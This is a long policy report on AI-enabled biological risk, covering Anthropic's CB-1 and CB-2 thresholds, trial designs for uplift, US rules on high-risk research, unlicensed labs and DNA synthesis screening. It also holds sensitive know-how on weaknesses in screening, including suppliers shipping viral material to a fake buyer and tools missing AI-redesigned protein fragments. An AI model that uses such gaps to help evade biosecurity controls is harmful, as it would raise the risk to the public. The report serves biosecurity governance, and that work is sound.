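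Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the one relevant to novices, covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type with that potential.

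Anthropic states in the summary of its September system card that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed section, it writes that it is difficult to be fully confident either way, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as having reached the threshold. The supporting evidence includes two long, computer-based virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a level of concern of 0.80. None of this measures how beginners perform in a laboratory, and anyone who cites the CB-1 label as proof that AI can turn a student into a weapons maker is claiming more than Anthropic does.

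The company decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, mainly because the model produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch. The biologists who tested it gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given a model the top score. MCNAIR, in an outside review, points out that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three rated the help with chemical weapons. One gave the model a zero, and the other two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. With so few raters, the result depends a good deal on who they are.

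Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 is also getting harder. Anthropic concluded that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold but wants Anthropic to say what score would have put it above. He also doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. CB-2 has no score fixed beforehand, a weakness it shares with the triggers that Luhachack and colleagues proposed.

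### A trial that could settle more of the dispute

The obvious next step is to repeat the 2025 trial with current models and enough successes for a meaningful comparison. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but no completed trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Recruiting more people without lengthening the trial would be expensive. If 6.6% of the internet group finished, as in 2025, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Giving people more time would probably be a better use of money. If 20% of the internet group finished in a longer trial, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling to 40%. These are rough estimates from a standard formula, but they suggest that the 2025 trial's short length was a bigger problem than its small size, given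 how difficult the tasks were.

A better trial would also ask participants to complete one continuous project with a harmless organism, including planning and choosing materials. They would need more practice with AI beforehand, since someone with a serious purpose would spend more than four hours learning to use it. One group would have only the internet, another a current chatbot, and a third an agent that could run software and perhaps laboratory robots. Adding biology graduates and working scientists would show whether AI helps them more than it helps beginners. The researchers should record every step, as Hong and colleagues did, to distinguish mistakes caused by bad advice from those caused by poor technique. They should also publish beforehand what size of effect would change their minds. METR gives a 15-percentage-point rise as an example of a result that would be easier to interpret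 now that there is a baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts, an effect few studies in this field have had on people who disagreed.

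METR wants a trial of this kind about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of the cost of a well-known written benchmark, and adding another model costs little once the participants are there. METR thinks the shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the money. It acknowledges an important weakness in the schedule, which is that some models would be released before they were tested. A company that learns after release that its model gives dangerous uplift can tighten the safeguards if it still controls the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so those would have to be tested before release.

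## Can oversight reach risky research and laboratories outside the present rules?

If AI brings difficult laboratory work within reach of more people, some of that work will happen in places that no funder or inspector visits. Governments could try to reach it with broader rules. In July 2026, for example, the White House stopped relying on a list of pathogens and barred federal money for research with a substantial risk of making any biological agent more dangerous. The new policy covers almost every microbe, but its ban applies only to federally funded work. It would not have applied to two unlicensed sites, a warehouse in California and a house in Las Vegas, because neither involved federal grants.

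### From fifteen named agents to any microbe

American oversight of dual-use research began in 2012, when federal agencies started reviewing projects that used one of 15 named agents or toxins and could have one of seven worrying effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. A 2014 policy required research institutions to review such projects too. In 2017 the government added a separate review for projects expected to create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

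A 2024 policy merged these schemes and covered more agents. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it would have put more studies through special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. But at a two-day workshop held by Gillum and Vogel, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who had to apply the policy found its language ambiguous and wanted federal guidance they could act on.

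The requirements were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace them. Reason (2025) reported that September that the administration had missed its own deadlines, and the replacement is dated 20 July 2026.

| Policy | What brought a project under the rules | What followed |
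|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | A listed agent and one of seven effects | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Creating or enhancing a potential pandemic pathogen | Review by the funding department |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents, or pandemic potential | Review, stricter for the riskier category |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven effects, and serious consequences for society | No federal money |

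*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents its approach as a shift from list-based to risk-based oversight. But the seven effects it covers are nearly the same as in 2012. The main changes are that they now apply to any agent and that a project likely to produce them loses its funding instead of going to review.

### What the policy bars

The policy mainly targets "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven effects, and if the result could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system.

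In general terms, the effects are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or avoid detection, making it more stable or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent. The first includes creating *mirror organisms*, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Some scientists fear these microbes could threaten all living things, while others think it is too early for a ban. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, notes that no government has yet outlawed making them.

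A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers projects that experts would expect to have more than a trivial chance of producing one of these effects. Federal agencies can fund these projects only after a review meant to ensure that they will not cross into the banned category. The policy also bars federal money for life-science research in countries of concern, including China.

The scientist who leads a project first judges whether it might qualify and must confirm that judgement in writing. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five people assess its risks and benefits. A single independent body serving all federal agencies then reviews the full assessment, normally within 90 days, or within 30 for an emergency or a matter of national security. Until now, the agency that wanted to fund a project often reviewed it too. Jay Bhattacharya, the director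 of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has argued that this practice should end.

The independent body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous. Even at that maximum rate, a scientist who wrongly signs one statement has a 75% chance of avoiding an audit. That chance falls to about 32% for a scientist who wrongly signs four.

A violator can immediately lose current federal grants and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the institution's. Compliance becomes material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could lead to a fraud case.

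### Too loose, too strict, or both

Lipsitch likes the 2026 policy less than its predecessor. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he warns that the ways officials could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The definition allows both extremes. Scientists routinely adapt microbes to infect laboratory mice so that they can test drugs, which changes the hosts those microbes infect. A strict official could count that as one of the seven effects, while a lenient one could decide that the consequences for society would never be significant and allow nearly everything.

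The policy is also unclear about how much benefits should count. It bans dangerous research outright, but a footnote asks reviewers to weigh the research's possible contribution to vaccines and drugs. A reviewer could use this footnote to keep valuable work out of the banned category, or could ignore it.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, is more critical and thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. She points out that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The policy allows for surprises by requiring a scientist who gets a dangerous result to stop work and report it within 24 hours. But a scientist who fails to recognise the danger can face the same five-year exclusion as one who hides it. That risk might reasonably lead a young researcher to choose another field.

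The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) makes a related objection. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomes the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards but would rather pay for safer facilities and training at home than ban useful work. That approach makes sense where the main danger is an accident, but it is less persuasive for a project whose published results would be dangerous however well the laboratory was run.

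The best evidence so far for a chilling effect comes from the 2025 order, which told agencies to suspend suspect projects while they waited for the new rules. NIH suspended 40 projects. Huxiu reports that about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, and that some of the others studied antibodies without using a pathogen. NIH has since paused at least several more. These suspensions show that officials read similar wording broadly when rushed, though a pause is not a final decision. Under the new policy, many of the tuberculosis projects should pass because of the second condition, on consequences for society. If they don't, that will support Gronvall's reading.

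Scientists are still waiting to find out how strict the US policy on high-risk research will be. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, and the general suspension ends only when agencies have issued guidance and the independent review body exists. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, though elsewhere it gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed the NIH guidance as awaited. Key terms such as "substantial risk" and "significant" therefore have no published worked examples from NIH, and those examples will probably affect how strict the policy is more than the definition itself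 will.

### Where the money stops

The policy is more hesitant to restrict AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects. Purely computational work, including using a model to design a new biological agent, falls outside the ban unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to produce the agent. In the meantime, a White House group will monitor developments.

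It makes sense for the ban to apply to making the physical agent rather than designing it, because production is easier to observe than calculation and more directly dangerous. But if one group publishes a design and another group without federal funding makes the agent, the ban applies to neither.

| Work | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded research | Assessment of every project; a ban or independent review for the riskiest |
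| Privately funded research at an institution with federal life-science grants | Assessment and a yearly report to the government, but no ban |
| Research at an institution without federal funding | Nothing binding; "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight |

The rule in the second row does extend oversight. A university must now look for risky work in all its laboratories, including those that a company or foundation funds, and report what it finds to its main federal funder. An institution that ignores the advice in the last row may later become ineligible for federal grants and contracts. A start-up that hopes to sell vaccines to the government will probably take this risk seriously, but a company that wants nothing from the government has no reason to.

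The White House acknowledges the gap in a footnote to the policy, which says that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law and that a group of agencies will explore what to do about private research. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, notes that the 2025 order had already asked for a strategy on research without federal funding. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* identifies the same weakness in American oversight generally and adds that the government lacks visibility as well as authority. Officials will find it hard to write a good law about private laboratories if they do not know what those laboratories are doing.

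Congress has not filled the gap, and the main proposals before it would not either. GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes three bills from early 2025. One would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research, which could make a university give up such work even when someone else pays for it. The other two would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk projects, much as the July policy now does. All three work through federal money. To cover a privately funded company, a law would need another basis, such as requiring a licence to operate.

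### More laboratories, more accidents

Most of this debate concerns deliberate misuse or a few notorious kinds of experiment. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that ordinary accidents deserve more attention. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, who wrote it, expect AI to increase the amount and speed of biological work, with more people attempting more ambitious experiments. Some will be hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories or new companies without a biosafety officer. Sudarshan and Hersman call them "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or ambiguous and who work at the edge of the rules or outside them.

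This argument does not depend on how many people want to commit bioterrorism, which is the hardest dispute about the subject. If AI enables more people to do risky work, accidents can increase even if there are no terrorists.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experienced laboratories carry out 1,000 risky projects a year and 1% of them lead to an accident, or 10 accidents. AI then allows these laboratories to do 1,500 projects a year at the same accident rate, and allows newcomers to do another 500 at a rate of 4%. The experienced laboratories now have 15 accidents and the newcomers have 20, so newcomers cause more than half the accidents while doing a quarter of the projects. If only the experienced laboratories have to report accidents, the official count rises from 10 to 15 while the true number rises to 35.

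Automation could, however, reduce accidents by removing some of the human errors that cause most laboratory infections. To keep the total at ten accidents in this example, the average rate across all 2,000 projects would have to fall from 1% to 0.5%. Good equipment might achieve that in a well-run laboratory, but it seems less likely in a rented garage.

Most laboratory accidents do little harm, but even licensed facilities can have serious ones. In 2019 a licensed animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released bacteria in its waste gas. More than 10,000 people tested positive for brucellosis, a disease that people normally catch from livestock. The Soviet release at Sverdlovsk also came from an established facility. Rules for newcomers would not have prevented either release, so governments should not take resources for those rules from oversight of the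 laboratories they already inspect.

GovAI's first priority is to require proof of biosafety training or procedures from anyone who wants access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities or to other controlled tools. This would give model developers some of the influence that funders have now. It could reach a small company that doesn't need a federal grant but wants the best model. The measure would miss people who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

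Sudarshan and Hersman also want a central register of accidents and near misses in AI-related biology, building on existing systems such as the one for select agents. Near misses matter because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. But people have to be willing to report them. American aviation encourages this by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The July research policy relies mainly on the threat of losing funds, which may get formal declarations signed but is a poor way to learn about honest mistakes. A register would probably work better if a separate office ran it and the funding agencies could not use it to punish people.

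The third measure would have insurers, investors and grant-makers check that laboratories meet biosafety standards before providing money or cover. This is the most promising way to reach private companies without waiting for Congress, since nearly all of these companies need an investor or an insurer. Insurers would first need accident figures to set premiums, which is another reason for the register. The last measure would set physical containment standards for autonomous laboratories, including when an experiment must stop until a person has reviewed it.

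Sudarshan and Hersman present biosafety as the foundation for other defences, not as a substitute for measures against deliberate attacks. This limit matters because someone planning an attack could also complete safety training. But routine safety checks may reveal unauthorised work, whatever its purpose.

NIH is moving in a similar direction for the laboratories it supports. Its biosafety guidelines are nearly 50 years old and cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so an unmodified natural pathogen can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend oversight to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would have to report any suspected laboratory infection, any release that could endanger the community and any incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, according to NIH's comparison of the draft with the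 current rules (NIH, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy was still a draft in late November. Compliance would also be a condition of NIH funding.

### A garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found refrigerators, freezers, hundreds of mice, and people in laboratory coats. The company using the building sold medical test kits and had no licence for the site.

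Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) visited in May 2023 and, judging by the labels, found at least 20 potentially infectious agents but no select agents. A House of Representatives committee criticised the CDC for not testing the samples, and its November 2023 report described a freezer labelled "Ebola". Local officials had already destroyed the material, so nobody can now confirm what all the containers held. In October 2023 federal prosecutors charged the man behind the business, Jia Bei Zhu, with selling misbranded medical tests and lying to regulators, but did not accuse him of making a weapon.

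Hardly any of the controls on dangerous biology would have led an official to this building. The company had no federal research grant to lose and, as far as the labels showed, no select agents to register. Even after the discovery, the city had to rely heavily on building and public health law to close the site.

Police and FBI agents discovered the second site on 31 January 2026, when they searched a house in Las Vegas. They found refrigerators containing vials of unidentified liquid and sent samples to a federal laboratory. Investigators linked the house to Zhu, who had been in custody since 2023, and arrested the property's manager. The authorities had Zhu's name and a reason to look for other properties from the Reedley investigation more than two years earlier, but they searched this house only after receiving a tip.

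These cases show that officials can depend on luck and alert local staff to find an unlicensed laboratory. Both cases trace back to one man, so they can't be used to estimate how many such laboratories exist. A cheap improvement would be to tell code inspectors, firefighters and landlords what an unlicensed laboratory looks like and whom to call. A federal agency would also need clear authority to test what these people find, even if it has no reason to suspect a listed agent.

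Community laboratories are shared workshops where members of the public can take classes and do simple biology, usually with harmless organisms. They advertise for members, so an inspector could find them with a web search, and many have managers who turn risky projects away. Heavy regulation could close labs that operate openly and leave people to work at home, where nobody would screen their projects. GovAI's training and reporting measures seem better suited to these groups than the penalties in the July policy.

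### Cloud and self-driving laboratories

Cloud laboratories create a different problem because customers submit experiments online and may never enter the building. In a *self-driving laboratory*, AI also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative expects AI agents to become more integrated with laboratory systems in the coming months, and these closed loops to produce gains that are hard to predict or reverse.

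Smith and colleagues propose three security tiers that would rank these laboratories by what they could make. For example, two hypothetical companies might both store no dangerous microbes. One has robots that mix chemicals and measure how well proteins stick together. The other can also assemble DNA, grow living cells and run a long project overnight without staff. The select agent rules treat the two alike, but the tiers would impose stricter checks on the second company because an intruder could do much more with its equipment.

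A company could move up a tier by buying one machine or updating its software, so somebody would have to reassess it after each major change. Operators would also have a commercial reason to place themselves in a low tier. An outside assessor could correct such self-ratings, but no American law requires one, and the proposal is voluntary until a government, funder or insurer adopts it.

Still, cloud laboratories are easier to oversee than scattered amateurs. A single operator handles orders from many customers, keeps digital records and can refuse a job, much as a DNA supplier can. A customer can deceive the operator by splitting a project among several companies, which is why Holko and others want someone to review the whole workflow. Even so, a basic check on customers would deter people who depend on cloud laboratories because they lack laboratory skills.

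### Rules that do not depend on grants

Other countries regulate the work itself, regardless of who funds it. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires anyone setting up a laboratory for pathogenic microbes to get approval or register it, and bars individuals from setting one up. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out medium-risk and high-risk biotechnology research, and they too need approval or registration. Buyers must record purchases of certain sensitive equipment and biological materials so that the authorities can trace them, and individuals may not own those items.

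On paper, this law closes the gap that the White House footnote describes, because a Chinese company cannot escape the rules by refusing government money. But its tracing requirements still cover only equipment on official lists, and its ban on laboratories run by individuals rules out some harmless amateur science. Enforcing the law, including finding hidden laboratories, also takes enough staff, and hiring them is much harder than passing the law.

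The Federal Select Agent Program conducted 196 inspections in 2024, when it had 230 registered entities. If a new American law covered 10,000 laboratories, a hypothetical but plausible number, the same rate would mean about 8,500 inspections a year. Congress would have to fund a much larger inspectorate or accept that most sites would rarely see an inspector.

Britain has a cheaper system. Anyone who wants to use premises for work with genetically modified microbes must first notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, and must wait for its consent before starting the riskiest classes of work. This applies to companies as well as universities. Most low-risk laboratories only have to fill in a form, so inspectors can concentrate on the rest. A dishonest operator will not fill in the form, but failing to do so is itself an offence. If America had a similar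 rule for pathogens, an official who found an undeclared laboratory in a warehouse could close it that day without having to prove what was in the freezers.

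## Can DNA synthesis screening hold as a control point?

An undeclared laboratory can go unnoticed for years, but it still has to obtain materials, which may include made-to-order DNA. A customer sends a supplier a genetic sequence as text, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. *DNA synthesis screening* means the supplier first checks the sequence and the customer. Some companies have done this voluntarily since the 2000s. In November 2026 the White House ordered official tests of the checks and attached penalties, but only for buyers with federal research money.

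Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the purchase of synthetic DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for concentrating on that point. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, wrote it, so they have a stake in the answer. They and outside researchers assessed more than 200 other possible targets for government intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

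They give three reasons. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen needs synthetic DNA. A DNA order also reveals far more about the buyer's purpose than a pipette order does. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, and amateurs cannot easily copy the process at home.

Price no longer stops many people from buying synthetic DNA. The genetic material for the 2002 poliovirus experiment cost $300,000, and IFP estimates that it would now cost less than $1,000. But no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so screening is still a precaution, and suppliers have had little commercial reason to pay for it.

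### What a supplier checks

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a regulated virus for vaccine research. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of *sequences of concern* (stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) and finds a match. The supplier also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they appear on a sanctions list. A reviewer looks at the match, may ask the customer to explain it, and releases the order if the explanation makes sense. Otherwise, the supplier refuses and reports the order. Either way, the supplier keeps a record, which could help investigators trace the material years later.

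*Beyond sequence similarity* treats the customer check as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse, but not as a substitute for checking the sequence. Checking the sequence can't replace the customer check either, because a virologist and a stranger with no laboratory might order the same gene, and only the customer check would distinguish them.

### From voluntary guidance to official tests

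*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA synthesis screening back to the poliovirus experiment. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed consortia to use it. The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010 as voluntary best practice, proposed that software classify each order by its single best match in a database. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had a person read the whole list of matches.

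HHS (2023), the US health department, later issued guidance that also covered customers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers. Under a White House policy issued in April 2024, recipients of federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, and from 13 October 2026 the minimum would fall to 50. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) explained in its compliance advice that makers of benchtop synthesizers would also have to build screening into their machines by the second date.

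The 2024 framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. They could also choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered that the framework be replaced within 90 days. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government's web page for suppliers, then stated only that agencies would revise or replace the rules.

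The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. Its main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will set the standards and test whether screening works. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that federal grantees will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers", which the health and agriculture departments will name on a public list.

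To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). A supplier can therefore no longer keep a suspicious order from the authorities to avoid losing a customer.

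The penalties match those in the July research policy, including up to five years without federal funding and possible fraud claims. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027, a year after the 2024 framework would have introduced the 50-nucleotide minimum.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | Senate bill S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal life-science grantees and their suppliers | Federal life-science grantees and their suppliers | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesizers to buyers in the United States |
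| Who checks the screening | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST | A federal audit system with surprise tests |
| Main penalty | Grant conditions | Loss of grants and up to five years' exclusion | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Status | Replaced | In force by stages until October 2027 | Introduced, not passed |

### Buyers, machines and budgets outside the policy

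*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The president's order was meant to extend screening to this research. NSTM-6 calls only for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and NTI finds no mechanism for doing so. A supplier that has customers with and without federal funding may decide it is simpler to screen everyone, but one whose customers all lack federal funding has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

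The policy is stricter on benchtop synthesizers. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and may be used offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has checked. But Gigi Gronvall is concerned that many unscreened machines are already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back existing machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require it.

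In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who run Sentinel Bio's programmes on the subject, wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that as far as they could tell, nobody in the world worked full-time on securing DNA synthesis machines. That neglect is hard to excuse because, according to IFP, few machines are in use so far, and building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

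Gronvall also points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. IFP partly agrees, and considers live pathogens about as important to secure as synthetic DNA. Screening DNA orders can't prevent theft from a laboratory freezer, so the older controls on stored microbes are still necessary.

The policy's biggest practical weakness is probably money. NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screeners and test the suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. The rest of the policy depends on this work, because suppliers need a verified screener to qualify and grantees cannot comply without qualified suppliers.

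NIST could build on existing work. IFP reports that a voluntary consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders* (2026) reports that NIST published a comparison of screening tools on a common test set in 2025, and that an international standard has included provisions on screening since 2024.

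### Two bills in Congress and proposals abroad

A future president could withdraw NSTM-6, and only Congress can extend compulsory screening to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including resellers. The department would review the rules at least every two years, compared with every four under NSTM-6.

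The bill would also create a system for recognising related orders across different suppliers without exposing customers' private information. But NSTM-6 is stronger on record-keeping and reporting, because the bill as introduced neither sets a period for keeping records nor expressly requires suppliers to report suspicious orders to the police. Commerce might add both requirements, but Congress would do better to put them in the law.

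A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as awaiting action in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its official title refers to DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it would also regulate sales, not just grants. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. Unlike S. 3741 as introduced, the combined law would cover sales to foreign customers. Commerce would write the rules, and NIST would test the screeners, including on AI-designed sequences.

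Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so NTI is aiming for a new law early in the next Congress. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of companies that make DNA. The AI companies would benefit because, with checks at DNA suppliers, preventing misuse would rely somewhat less on safeguards in their own models. DNA makers that already screen would benefit because a law would impose the same cost on their competitors.

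Other governments have mostly got as far as proposals:

- **United Kingdom:** The government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 and has since named mandatory screening a priority.
- **European Union:** The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act of December 2025. The rest of the package is largely deregulatory, and the screening rules need the approval of the European Parliament and member states.
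- **New Zealand:** The government has introduced legislation that contains screening requirements.

IFP reported in June 2026 that no screening mandate was yet in operation. In October, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules might still spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American buyers. In one example, a German supplier told IFP's contributors that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants under the 2024 framework.

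### How well screening works in tests

Suppliers have screened orders poorly in the past. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) cites a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered material from a dangerous virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. Critics strongly disputed the method of a 2025 study of this kind, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies conducted with industry and government also found current screening inadequate against a determined buyer.

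The screening software alone performs better, even on AI-designed sequences. Developers have patched the tools that once missed some AI-redesigned proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether four patched tools still worked on shorter pieces of AI-redesigned sequences. The team included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

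Researchers tested four screening tools entirely on computers, using the sequences of 5,505 proteins of concern, most of them AI redesigns, and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison. Two of the tools performed about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides, the new American minimum, as on full sequences. A third missed too many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better.

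The team scored each tool from −1 to 1, where 1 means every answer is right and 0 means the tool does no better than chance. On 50-nucleotide sequences, the four tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8. If half the sequences were dangerous, a tool that got 75% of each group right would score 0.5, and one that got 90% right would score 0.8. A supplier's choice of software therefore matters considerably, which is a good argument for having NIST test the tools.

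The test was easier than real screening in one way, because the team selected only redesigns that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length. The results show that detection mostly holds up when sequences get shorter, but not what share of all AI designs the tools would catch. Several members of the team also work for companies that make DNA or screening software. The team still acknowledged that detection weakened as designs became less like natural proteins, and that nobody yet has a working tool that judges a sequence by its function instead.

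Wittmann and colleagues think that current design tools mostly cannot produce working proteins different enough to evade the patched software. Monrad and colleagues, who are more worried, wrote in November that AI agents may leave many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates, and that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. Both could be right, since the first judgement is about protein design tools and the second is about agents that can use many tools. Either way, software that passes NIST's tests in 2027 will need testing again soon afterwards, so a review every four years would be much too slow for this part of the policy.

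Watermarking, which Panjabi included in his proposed triggers, is at an earlier stage. A biological design tool would hide a pattern in each sequence it produced, which a supplier or investigator could later use to identify the tool. Developers would have to show that the pattern did not spoil the protein. Even then, a watermark would not show whether a design was dangerous, and many tools would never add one. Watermarking seems more useful for tracing a design than for deciding whether to ship the DNA.

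### Cost, privacy and delay

Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up their publications, employers and legal status. IFP cites a study that put the cost per customer at $14.04 for a human check and $1.18 for an AI-assisted one, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add about 7% to 20% to the price of a customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

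False alarms could be a bigger burden than the checks themselves. Take a hypothetical supplier that handles 100,000 orders a year and whose software wrongly flags 2% of them. Staff would have to review 2,000 harmless orders while the researchers who placed them waited. At an hour each, the reviews would take one person roughly a year of full-time work. *Beyond sequence similarity* confirms that software flags harmless sequences merely because they come from regulated organisms. Better lists would reduce the problem. S. 3741 would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers offer universities a faster review, but small companies and independent scientists would still wait longer, even when their work was equally safe.

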